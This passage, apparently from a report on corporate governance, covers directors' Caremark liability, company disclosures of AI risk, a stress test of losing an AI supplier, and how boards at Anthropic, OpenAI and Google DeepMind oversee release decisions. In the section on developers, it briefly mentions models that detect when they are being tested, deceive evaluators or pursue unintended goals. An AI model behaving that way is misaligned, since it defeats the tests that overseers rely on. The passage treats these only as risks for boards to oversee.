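Peregrine also expected lawsuits over the pandemic. There were many, but most shareholders complained about what companies had said rather than how they had prepared. For instance, they accused companies of exaggerating a vaccine's prospects or playing down the damage to sales. In a Delaware case about the vaccine developer Vaxart, shareholders alleged that directors had let a hedge fund profit unfairly from the company's vaccine work. The Court of Chancery dismissed the derivative claims in 2021. No Delaware court appears to have found directors liable for failing to prepare a company for COVID-19.

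The legal test explains why. Most companies had no legal duty to prepare for a pandemic, so they broke no law by leaving it off the risk register. A shareholder using the first route would have had to show that the board made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system. A company with an ordinary ERM process could easily rebut that claim, even though the process might have been bad at finding rare disasters.

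The second route to liability is no easier. Most directors probably never saw the warnings published in 2019. Suppose the invented company's board did see Risk B on its register, with a 1.5% chance a year of an $800 million loss, and decided to spend nothing on it. Delaware law would usually protect that decision, even if it bankrupted the company, because it is a business judgment about how much to pay to reduce a risk.

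Shareholders would also have trouble separating the loss the board caused from the loss that came with the company's industry.

The second Boeing case came closest to testing whether directors can be held liable for failing to prepare. The shareholders based their claim partly on the loss of experienced workers during the pandemic. The directors had heard about this loss repeatedly, and it plainly affected safety, but Vice Chancellor Zurn still classed it as a business risk.

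Directors are more likely to be held liable where the law requires preparation. US brokerage firms, for example, must keep a written business continuity plan. Directors who knowingly let their firm operate without one would be ignoring a legal violation, although shareholders would still have to connect the violation to the loss.

### What this means for AI

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim over AI risk, but earlier cases suggest which claims could succeed. If a retailer loses $50 million because its forecasting model orders too many coats, the directors have at worst made a poor business decision. But if its hiring model rejects applicants because of their race, the company may be breaking discrimination law, which applies whether a person or a program makes the choice. Directors who learned of this and let it continue could be in much the same position as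 the board of Regions Bank.

It is harder to hold directors liable under the doctrine for harm caused by outsiders. If a criminal used a developer's model to attack a hospital, the developer would resemble SolarWinds, because hackers also used that company's product against others. According to Sultanian, the court in the B. Riley case also held that oversight duties concern compliance inside the company rather than detecting misconduct by third parties. Without a law that requires safeguards, deciding how much to spend on preventing misuse looks like a business judgment.

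New AI statutes can change this by turning some of those judgments into legal duties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Suppose such a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for dangerous abilities, then releases one without the tests. Shareholders could have called that reckless even before the law, but now they could also call it illegal. If directors had known and done nothing, shareholders would have the beginnings of a claim by the second route.

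The first route could also matter for AI developers. Blue Bell's board had to monitor food safety because the company sold nothing but ice cream. A developer that earns nearly all its money from a few models depends on them in the same way, so its board would be unwise to go without regular reports on whether the company follows the laws governing those models. Where a statute requires companies to report safety incidents to a regulator, those reports are dated documents that shareholders can later ask to see. Amendments in 2025 narrowed shareholders' access to company records, so it matters more whether such a report went to the board.

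Even under a statute, not every dangerous release would lead to liability. A developer might write a framework so vague that it is hard to violate. A board that receives frequent safety reports and approves a plan for each problem would have the defense that worked for Boeing, even if the plans kept failing.

Derivative suits also compensate the company, not the people it harmed. The families of the listeria victims get nothing from the Blue Bell case unless they own shares, and any damages depend on what the outbreak cost the company. If an AI model did great harm that nobody could trace to its developer, the company might lose nothing, leaving its shareholders with no loss to sue over. Caremark liability therefore accounts for harm to outsiders only to the extent that the company also loses money.

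### Too weak or too strict?

Critics who think the doctrine is too weak can point to the result of nearly every case. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Bloomberg Law that the courts could use the Blue Bell case to explain what directors must do while setting the standard "at such an extreme level that it has no real bite". Insurers have paid many of the settlements, so directors have paid little of the cost themselves. Even Boeing's record settlement was only about a tenth of the more than $2.2 billion in penalty and compensation that the company had agreed to pay in January 2021 to resolve a criminal charge over the 737 MAX.

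Others think the courts have already gone too far. Charles Elson, a retired law professor who sits on Blue Bell's board, said the original standard was so high that nobody expected a board to be caught by it until Marchand. Since then, companies have paid nine-figure sums to settle claims that no court had found to be true. Some companies have left Delaware for Nevada or Texas, and a ruling against Blue Bell's directors might lead more to leave. Texas law explicitly presumes that directors act in good faith. Delaware judges apply a similar presumption without a statute, so the difference may be smaller than lawyers in Texas suggest.

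Treating reports as evidence could also leave directors less informed, because managers would write fewer frank reports about a factory if every one could later support a lawsuit. The second Boeing ruling reduces that danger. Wachtell Lipton (2026), which advises companies, welcomed it as a reminder that a documented, good-faith effort protects directors. For a board that depends on managers for nearly all its information, preserving frank reporting probably matters more than the comfort the ruling gives directors.

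For rare disasters, though, the critics who call the doctrine weak have the better case. The doctrine gives boards a good reason to set up a reporting system for their main legal duties, as Boeing did after its first settlement, but almost no reason to prepare for a pandemic or any other loss that doesn't involve breaking the law. Extending it to such losses would be a poor remedy. After a disaster, a judge would have to decide whether it had been worth spending $10 million a year to prevent a 1.5% risk, and directors afraid of being judged in hindsight would probably spend the money preparing for a repeat of the most recent disaster.

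## How do boards oversee AI in companies that use it?

Most companies buy AI models, or software that contains them, from a few large suppliers, and many of their other suppliers do the same. Their boards are better placed than they were before the pandemic in one respect, because almost every large company now names AI as a risk. But naming the risk shows little about whether a company could keep operating if its AI failed.

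### From 12% to 83%

The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). By contrast, a third of the Fortune 500 mentioned a pandemic in 2018.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 30,000 US annual filings and found that 43% of those for 2024 mentioned AI in their risk sections, up from 4% for 2020. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) found that smaller companies in the UK mention AI risk less often. In 2025, 58% of reports from companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market mentioned it, compared with 6% of reports from companies on AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies.

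The rise was too fast to reflect only a change in how companies use AI. *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025) reports that the S&P 500 figure had already reached 58% in 2024 and that The Conference Board counts robotics and automation as AI. Lawyers also had a reason to add AI quickly, since well-drafted risk factors help defend companies against fraud accusations, according to White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors*.

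Jaworski and Sutton also tried to measure how informative the disclosures are. They had a language model grade each passage in 9,821 UK annual reports. To count as substantive, a passage about risk had to describe how the harm would happen and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" did not qualify. In 2025, 643 of 1,561 reports mentioned AI risk, but they classed the disclosure as substantive in only 67 of those 643. The grading is rough because a single person labelled the passages used to check the model, but grading errors alone probably don't explain such a wide gap.

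Unlike pandemics, then, AI is a risk that most large companies mention, but few explain what they would do about it.

### Reputation first, catastrophe almost never

Reputation was the most common AI concern in S&P 500 filings in 2025, cited by 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%, according to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*. Forty-five companies cited AI projects that fail to deliver, and 42 cited embarrassing mistakes by systems that deal with customers. Only 18 companies, fewer than 4% of the index, cited their exposure to outside technology suppliers.

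Executives rank the dangers differently. In The Conference Board's survey of 130 executives, 58% named cybersecurity and data breaches among the most significant AI risks to their company. Filings may understate this concern because companies' existing long sections on cyber attacks do not always mention AI.

Severe scenarios are almost absent. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI passages in 50 filings closely and found nothing about dangerous AI capabilities, the displacement of workers or failures that spread between AI systems. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked beyond annual filings to other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They checked for 24 AI risks, and the results for the 100 largest companies include:

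| AI risk | Companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 15% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| AI acting against its users' or designers' goals | 2% |
| Failures from AI systems interacting | 1% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |

Saeri and colleagues compared these figures with the judgments of 272 AI risk experts and found no sign that companies mention the most severe risks more often (correlation −0.16, 95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). Weapons and cyber attacks, which experts rated among the most severe risks, are an apparent exception, but that row counts a company that mentions better phishing emails the same as one that mentions biological weapons.

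Almost a third of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks. This can't be compared directly with the 83% figure for the S&P 500, because the 24 risks don't include legal costs or falling behind competitors, the most common AI risks in US filings.

Insurers' filings come closest to describing an economy-wide scenario. According to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway discuss "systemic loss events" set off by automated financial systems moving together. But Saeri and colleagues recorded no AI risks for Berkshire, so the example is doubtful.

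Annual filings cover risks to the company and its securities, so it would be unreasonable to expect a furniture chain to warn investors about AI-designed weapons. But losing an AI supplier could directly stop a company's sales, and only 12% of UK reports in 2025 mentioned any AI risk involving suppliers or other third parties.

### Who is responsible

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote, found that 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8%, disclosed board oversight of AI (*Mind the Governance Gap*, 2026). Larger companies were more likely to disclose it. ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* found such disclosure at 22% of S&P 500 companies in 2025. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, an analysis for the voting adviser Glass Lewis, found it at 54% of S&P 100 companies.

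ISS concluded that companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to govern it, which may be true. But a board can oversee AI without announcing it, so the 8% is better read as the share of companies that tell investors who is responsible. In a global survey reported in Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, 26% of directors said their board discussed AI at every meeting. Other boards presumably discuss it less often.

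Among S&P 100 companies that disclosed how their boards oversee AI, 63% assigned it to a committee and 37% to the full board. The committee is usually the audit committee, as it is for cybersecurity, according to *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, an EY memo by Henderson and Smith. The share of S&P 500 boards with a technology committee has risen slowly, from 10% in 2018 to 17% in 2026.

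Some companies divide oversight of AI between the full board and its committees. According to Wenger, Lockheed Martin's full board keeps primary responsibility for AI, while its audit committee considers AI in accounting and another committee considers it in classified programmes. Citigroup's technology committee reviews the bank's policies on generative AI. Lockheed's arrangement puts each use of AI before directors who know that part of the business, but it depends on the full board to notice when several uses rely on the same supplier.

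### How many directors know about AI?

Estimates for the S&P 500 vary widely:

| Source | Date | Directors with AI expertise | Companies with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | 2025 | 2.7% | – |
| Henderson and Smith | 2026 | 5% | 37% |
| Morgan Stanley, using ISS data | June 2026 | About 20% | 68% |

The counts probably differ mainly because they define AI experience differently. Henderson and Smith counted directors whose AI experience the company cited in its proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before the annual meeting. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) used ISS's own classification of directors' skills and left out executives. Companies also disagree about what counts as AI experience. In an earlier EY analysis of the Fortune 100, reported by Corporate Compliance Insights, AI experience ranged from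 running a company that was expanding its use of AI to completing a certificate in AI ethics.

The figures also depend on the year: Henderson and Smith's was only 1% in 2022. The share of directors with AI experience can also be much smaller than the share of companies with at least one such director. If 5% of directors had AI experience and companies recruited directors at random, a board of 11 would have a 43% chance of including at least one with that experience (1 − 0.95¹¹). The 5% and 37% figures are therefore compatible, even though the first makes AI expertise seem much rarer.

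Boards do not seem to have gained this expertise mainly by recruiting. Morgan Stanley found that 62% of directors with AI skills had joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, almost the same share as for all directors. Some of these directors have probably learned about AI since then, and some companies have probably begun to describe a director's existing technology experience as AI expertise.

Only 23% of executives surveyed by The Conference Board considered their board highly fluent in AI, and 25% said it had low or no fluency. ISS warns about boards that rely on a "lone expert". The other directors may defer to that person, who may know a lot about building models but little about the company's contracts. A director who doesn't understand how a model works can still ask how long the company could manage without it, although some expertise helps in judging the answer.

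### What investors ask for

In Glass Lewis's 2024 survey, 65% of US investors thought every company should clearly disclose how its board oversees AI, and 49% wanted responsibility for that oversight written into a committee charter or similar document. Yet even among the S&P 100, Wenger found that only 28% of companies disclosed both board oversight of AI and an AI policy.

Investors have put little pressure on directors over how they oversee AI. In Glass Lewis's 2025 survey, 67% of investors said they judged AI issues case by case. Shareholders gave the chairs of audit, risk and technology committees average support of 97% in 2026, according to Henderson and Smith. An advisory committee to the Securities and Exchange Commission has recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how the board oversees it and report its material effects on the business. This would make filings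 easier to compare, but a company could do all three without testing what happens when its AI stops working.

### A month without the main supplier

Suppose an online retailer sells $40 million of goods a month. Customers pay when their orders ship. The retailer buys $28 million of stock a month and pays manufacturers one month after receiving it. It also spends $10 million a month on wages, rent and other costs it cannot cut quickly. It has $14 million in cash.

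For a reverse stress test, the directors define failure as running out of cash. The retailer has $14 million in cash and has to pay $38 million over the month, so it would run out if it received only $24 million from customers. A 40% fall in sales for one month would be enough to make it fail.

The danger would look much smaller in the accounts. If sales halved to $20 million, the retailer would report a loss of only $4 million after subtracting $14 million for the goods it sold and $10 million in other costs. But it would still have to pay for all the stock it received the month before, so its cash would fall by $18 million.

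Managers next ask what could reduce sales by 40% for a month. One possible cause is losing access to the AI supplier's model, which the retailer uses to check every order for fraud, answer four out of five customer messages and decide what to reorder. An ordinary technical fault would probably last hours or days, but a security breach, bankruptcy, legal dispute or government order could make the model unavailable for much longer.

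Assume that staff can check only half the usual number of orders by hand. Each week the retailer receives $5 million instead of $10 million and pays out $9.5 million:

| Week | Operations | Customers | Cash at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff check orders by hand and a backlog builds up | Most messages go unanswered | $9.5 million |
| 2 | Popular goods run out because nobody has reordered them | Buyers cancel late orders | $5 million |
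| 3 | Temporary staff start work but need training | Regular customers try other shops | $0.5 million |
| 4 | Manufacturers hear of the trouble and want payment in advance | Some customers do not come back | None after the first day |

The retailer could survive if staff could check 70% of orders by hand, which would leave it with $4 million at the end of the month. If it could instead switch to a second model after a week, it would have $11 million. If keeping that model tested and ready costs $600,000 a year, and the company's failure would destroy $100 million of value, the second model pays for itself, on average, when the chance of such an outage is above 0.6% a year.

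The directors should have asked some questions before the outage:

- **Which services depend on this supplier, and how long can each one stop?** Someone needs a list to answer this. In Morgan Stanley's survey of 200 executives involved in AI governance, only 41% said their company had a complete inventory of its AI models with a named owner for each.
- **How many orders can staff process by hand, and when did they last try?** People forget how to do work that a model has done for two years. Switching the model off for an afternoon would give a better answer than a manager's estimate.
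- **What does the contract allow?** The supplier may be able to suspend the service or retire a model at short notice.
- **Who else depends on the same supplier?** The retailer's payment processor and delivery company may use the same model, or the second supplier may rent computers from the same cloud provider.
- **Would insurance pay?** The outage causes no physical damage, which many policies require.

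Outsiders can learn little from annual reports about how many companies depend on the same AI suppliers. Jaworski and Sutton found that 98 UK reports in 2025 named Microsoft as an AI supplier, 47 named Google, 42 named Amazon and 38 named OpenAI. Another 65 indicated that the company relied on an outside provider but did not name it. Fewer than one report in five mentioned any AI supplier, so the real concentration could be higher or lower.

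If one of these suppliers failed for a month, thousands of its customers might try to move to competitors in the same week. The retailer's second model would be of little use if its supplier had no spare capacity, so the contract with that supplier should reserve some.

### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

AI can also create risks for companies that do not use it. On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Companies use cryptography to keep data secret and to confirm who is at the other end of a connection, so almost every business depends on it. The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), was brief:

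| What the developers disclosed | What they did not disclose |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed | Which algorithms have them |
| Researchers found them in recent months while testing unreleased models | The methods they used and exactly when they found them |
| They are not an immediate threat to the public | How long that will remain true, or what an attack would require |
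| They do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Which existing products or companies are most exposed |

The post-quantum standards are newer methods that use different mathematics and are designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to these standards several years from now, but they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Three days before the announcement, eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call for everyone to move as soon as possible, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

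The developers had good reason to withhold the details, since publishing them could help attackers. But without them, an ordinary company cannot work out its own exposure and has to rely on the developers' assurance that there is no immediate threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this assurance as a strong sign that disaster is not imminent. The accelerated deadlines suggest that the two developers do not expect to have several years to spare, or at least do not want to count on having them.

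A board can act without the missing details. It can ask where the company uses the older cryptography, which of those systems belong to suppliers, and when each system will stop using it. Data that must stay secret for a long time deserves priority, because an attacker can copy encrypted files now and read them later if a method becomes available. A hospital's patient records, which may need to stay secret for decades, are therefore more urgent than a shop's delivery schedule, which loses its value within days.

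This warning is more useful than the pandemic warnings of 2019 because it comes with a specific remedy that companies can start adopting now. The remedy will take work, though, and much of it is outside any one company's control. The retailer can update its own website but has to wait for its bank and payment processor to update their systems. Every company will also want the same specialists at the same time. A second AI supplier would not protect the retailer if both suppliers used the same vulnerable algorithm.

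### Does AI need its own place on the agenda?

Some directors will object that boards already have too many special topics. Part-time directors must divide their attention among cybersecurity, climate, geopolitics and now AI. A committee for each new subject would leave less time for the company as a whole, so in their view AI belongs in the ordinary ERM process.

The examples above mostly support that view. The retailer's outage is a supplier risk, and the cryptography problem is a cybersecurity risk. A separate AI committee might discuss both without the directors who oversee suppliers, cash and computer systems. Many large companies are already building AI governance into their existing risk and oversight structures, though unevenly, according to a summary of Conference Board research (Morrison, 2026, *AI Governance*).

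A board can also narrow its oversight to the AI risks that matter to its business. Saeri and colleagues propose a similar approach to disclosure, in which every large company would report on a few common risks, such as AI-assisted cyber attacks, and add others according to its industry and how it uses AI. A bank would add fraud, for example. The retailer's board could focus on suppliers, fraud and customer service and set aside most of the 24 risks.

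But managing AI risks through ordinary ERM works only if the ERM process is sound, and most organisations do not rate theirs as mature. A risk register could also list the outage as separate, moderate risks for the retailer's fraud, customer service and purchasing teams, so nobody would see that together they could use up the company's cash in just over three weeks.

Most companies that use AI therefore don't need a new board committee, but someone does need to look across the existing entries. The chief risk officer, or another executive in a smaller company, could keep the list of AI suppliers and show the board once a year which failure would stop the most sales. A company that sells little besides an AI-based service has a stronger case for a technology committee, because a model failure would stop nearly all its revenue at once.

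## How do the boards of AI developers oversee risks to the public?

The boards of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have to oversee dangers that their companies create for others. These developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The online retailer could fail if its AI supplier's model were unavailable for a month, but the model can also harm people who have never paid for it. Criminals might misuse it, or it might pursue a goal that nobody at the company chose. Ordinary ERM is poorly suited to overseeing these dangers to the public.

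### A loss larger than the company

Enterprise risk management (ERM) measures a risk mainly by what the company would lose. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that one of its models causes a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, including the developer's entire value. A safety measure would halve that chance for $2 billion a year.

| | Developer alone | Everyone, including the developer |
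|---|---|---|
| Loss if it happens | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Expected annual loss | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Annual saving from the measure | $500 million | $5 billion |
| The measure pays if the annual chance is above | 0.4% | 0.04% |

The measure costs the developer more than it saves the developer, even though its benefit to the world far exceeds that cost. If the true chance is between 0.04% and 0.4% a year, a board can follow its risk process faithfully and still make the wrong decision for the public.

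Making the developer liable for all the damage would not close this gap, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A fast-growing company may not even be able to pay what it is worth, because much of its value is profit that investors expect later. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (Reuters, via KSL). It had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026). After a catastrophe, victims might collect some of that money, but the expected profits would probably be gone.

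A risk register gives the top score to any loss that would bankrupt the developer, so it doesn't distinguish among such losses by how much they would harm the public. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) found that risk teams at large technology companies mostly dealt with business risks, such as lawsuits and damage to reputation.

A company's legal form can at least allow its directors to spend the $2 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's directors, for example, must balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's stated mission and the interests of people affected by its conduct. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this form does not make directors directly accountable to the public or align their incentives with the public's interests.

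### How far does the pandemic comparison go?

As with COVID-19, there have been many warnings about AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) cites experts' concerns about cyber attacks, biological weapons and even human extinction. A retailer's director could easily have missed the pandemic reports of 2019, but a director of an AI developer has no excuse for missing the warnings about AI, because some come from the company itself. According to KSL, Anthropic has said that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. Mowshowitz complains that the company's prospectus mentions the second possibility only briefly.

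Schuett (2023, updated 2024) found in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that these developers did not seem to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. The finding relies on public information, so some companies may have had these under other names. Anthropic's board has since set up a safety and risk committee.

The harm could also affect many victims at once. Customers use copies of the same model, so a trick that gets one user past its safeguards may work for every user. Rival developers can develop the same ability at about the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

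The comparison fails on control, because a developer chooses when to train and release a model, whereas no airline could postpone the pandemic. Delaying training or release is a stronger precaution than anything on the dishwasher maker's list, but a developer that waits alone may simply let a competitor go first. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other developers do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

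Developers also have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds of one, whereas Marani and colleagues had data on 395 epidemics. A few years without a catastrophe are little evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance were 10% a year, four years without one would be more likely than not (0.9⁴ ≈ 66%). Developers therefore have to rely on forecasts and on tests of their models, and a test is less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested.

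Finally, there may be no chance to recover from the first event. Many Asian companies had a pandemic plan in 2020 because they had been through SARS. AI developers cannot count on a similar earlier event to learn from. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the developer publishes them, nobody can take them back.

Cash, insurance and spare suppliers would help the developer survive a catastrophe but do little for anyone else. A reverse stress test is still useful if directors define failure as serious harm to the public instead of running out of money. Triggers are useful too, as long as they come before the dangerous step, which may be earlier than release because a model can cause harm during training or while only the company's own staff are using it.

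### What directors do not hear

Directors of AI developers, like other directors, depend on executives for information, but these executives may also be racing to release a product. Schuett's 2022 paper applies the three lines model to this problem. Research leads and product managers would manage the risks of their own models, and an executive such as the chief scientist would have final responsibility. Risk specialists and internal audit would check their work, as in other companies.

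An auditor would help a board mainly by finding risks that nobody manages. For example, the team that trains a model might assume that the security team watches for employees who misuse it, while the security team watches only for outside hackers. Neither team would report a problem, because each would think the other was handling it. An auditor who compared the two teams' duties could tell the board that neither team manages the risk.

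There is little evidence that the three lines model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, in AI or anywhere else. The evidence on internal audit alone is somewhat better, but it includes a survey of just 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. In that survey, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. Critics say the model can create a false sense of security, since everyone assumes another line will catch mistakes.

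The later paper makes a narrower and stronger case for internal audit. A CRO tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that figure. For a developer, much of this would mean checking the tests behind a claim that a model is safe. Schuett gives several reasons why such tests can mislead:

- The developer may not test for a particular ability.
- A model may behave differently in the real world than in the laboratory.
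- The people who run the tests may be the people who built the model and want to release it.
- Tests usually show what a model does but not why, so they could miss deception.

Internal audit could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all committed to pause if their safeguards are inadequate. A pause would be extremely costly, so the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. An auditor could attend their meetings and give employees a safe way to report concerns.

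Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out what the auditors would examine. Each kind of audit would tell the board something different:

| What auditors examine | What the board would learn | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect what it can do | Whether someone could steal it |
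| The systems around it | Whether staff would detect misuse or theft and stop it | How dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Whether the right people made a decision with the right information | Whether the technical safeguards work |

Governance audits are the cheapest and cause the least delay, so a company under pressure might be tempted to do only those. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the danger with the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-response policies but did not fix known vulnerabilities in its systems. Hackers exploited them in 2017.

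Another difficulty is that auditors usually review high-risk areas only once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so a developer could release three models between audits. They suggest adding rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks, but even these would take up between two-fifths and half of the time between releases.

Choosing auditors involves a similar compromise. Employees know the systems and can see secret material, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm looks more independent, although it may sell the company other services, and the developer would have to share its most sensitive files with it. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. That person would still need protection from a powerful founder. Schuett warns that senior management can capture internal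 audit, and the auditors' independence is of little use if the board they report to always sides with the chief executive.

### A limit chosen before training

An auditor can tell directors whether the safeguards work, but not how much risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues propose that a developer first state how much risk of harm to society it will tolerate, then turn that tolerance into pairs of thresholds. Each pair would specify a level of model capability and how good the protections must be by the time a model reaches it.

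In one fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, can continue development only once it has reached a specified level of security. The aim is to keep the yearly chance of causing more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

Suppose the invented developer adopts this rule, and a new model scores 63% halfway through training. Directors would hear that the model has crossed the first threshold and that the security team believes it has met the second. Without the rule, they might hear only that the model is "within our safety framework". If the company also has internal audit, directors might learn that 40 former contractors can still open the model's files. Training would then pause until someone removed their access. An executive who wanted to continue would have to ask the board for an exception, which is harder than persuading a colleague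 that the safeguards are good enough.

The figures are the weak point of this proposal. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to connect a test score to a probability of damage, so a board could end up with the "false precision" that one director complained of in the Tapestry Networks discussions. The US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Aircraft fly enough for engineers to gather extensive evidence about their parts, but AI developers have no comparable evidence.

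A company may also not be the right one to choose the limit, because it would be deciding how much risk other people must bear. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set it. In early 2025 no regulator had done so, and no developer had explicitly set such a limit either. A rough limit chosen by the board would still be better than none, provided directors agreed on it before the final training run. Once the model exists and has a release date, directors know what the company could lose by setting a strict limit.

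### Who can stop a release?

The board's oversight at Anthropic depends largely on who chooses the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for investors, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that holds special shares and uses them to elect four of the seven directors. The trust is independent, and its trustees should have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the trust as the company's main addition to the usual form of a public benefit corporation. The trustees choose their own successors.

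In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each and listed on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026). The new shareholders have little power over the board because a special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. This lets them elect the other three directors as long as a majority of the co-founders agree.

The trust also loses its majority if one of its four seats is empty. This was the case in late October, when the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, states that the chief executive could break a tie before the listing.

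The trust does not fully control its fourth seat either. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that one of the trust's directors is "designated". The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice of that director, or its removal of the director without cause, and put the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own, one short of a majority. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

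Whether this makes the public less safe depends on the founders and employees, who may care more about safety than outside investors do. But employees often own shares, so a long delay could cost them a lot of money. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the arrangement.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions. The trust's shares carry no vote on matters put to stockholders generally, so its main option would be the slow process of replacing directors, who would then have to overrule management. The board could act faster, but law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen any explicit rule requiring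 a decision to release a dangerous model to go to the board.

The safety and risk committee is the natural place for such a decision. In October its two members were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official who had been finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors. Both know how to run large organisations, but they would need independent technical advice to challenge Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the trust, which he thinks looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair has a background in global health, and the other trustees are a former head of the US central bank, a national security expert and a physicist.

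At OpenAI, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can overrule that decision. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The foundation also appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company.

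Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, which weakens the foundation's oversight. The foundation also owns 26% of the business, so a costly delay would reduce the value of its own assets. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for these directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings without a vote.

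OpenAI's history also shows that directors with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive can lose a dispute with one whom employees and investors support. In November 2023, its board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety, so the episode does not show what would happen if a board blocked a model. The committee's power to delay a model may be easier to use, because that is a much smaller step than dismissing the chief executive.

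Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so Alphabet's management and board have the power to overrule its executives. Shareholders elect the board, and Alphabet's two founders have long held special shares with about half of the votes. DeepMind has an internal Responsibility and Safety Council, but Schuett described it as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethics principles. Alphabet has an advantage over its rivals because it earns most of its money elsewhere and could easily afford to delay a model. But its directors have to divide their attention among many businesses.

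| Developer | Who decides on a release | Who can overrule them | Who appoints the overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Management, with no clear rule requiring a board vote | The board | The trust (four seats) and, in practice, the founders (three) |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board |
| Google DeepMind | Its executives | Alphabet's management and board | Alphabet's shareholders |

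### Duties in Europe and California

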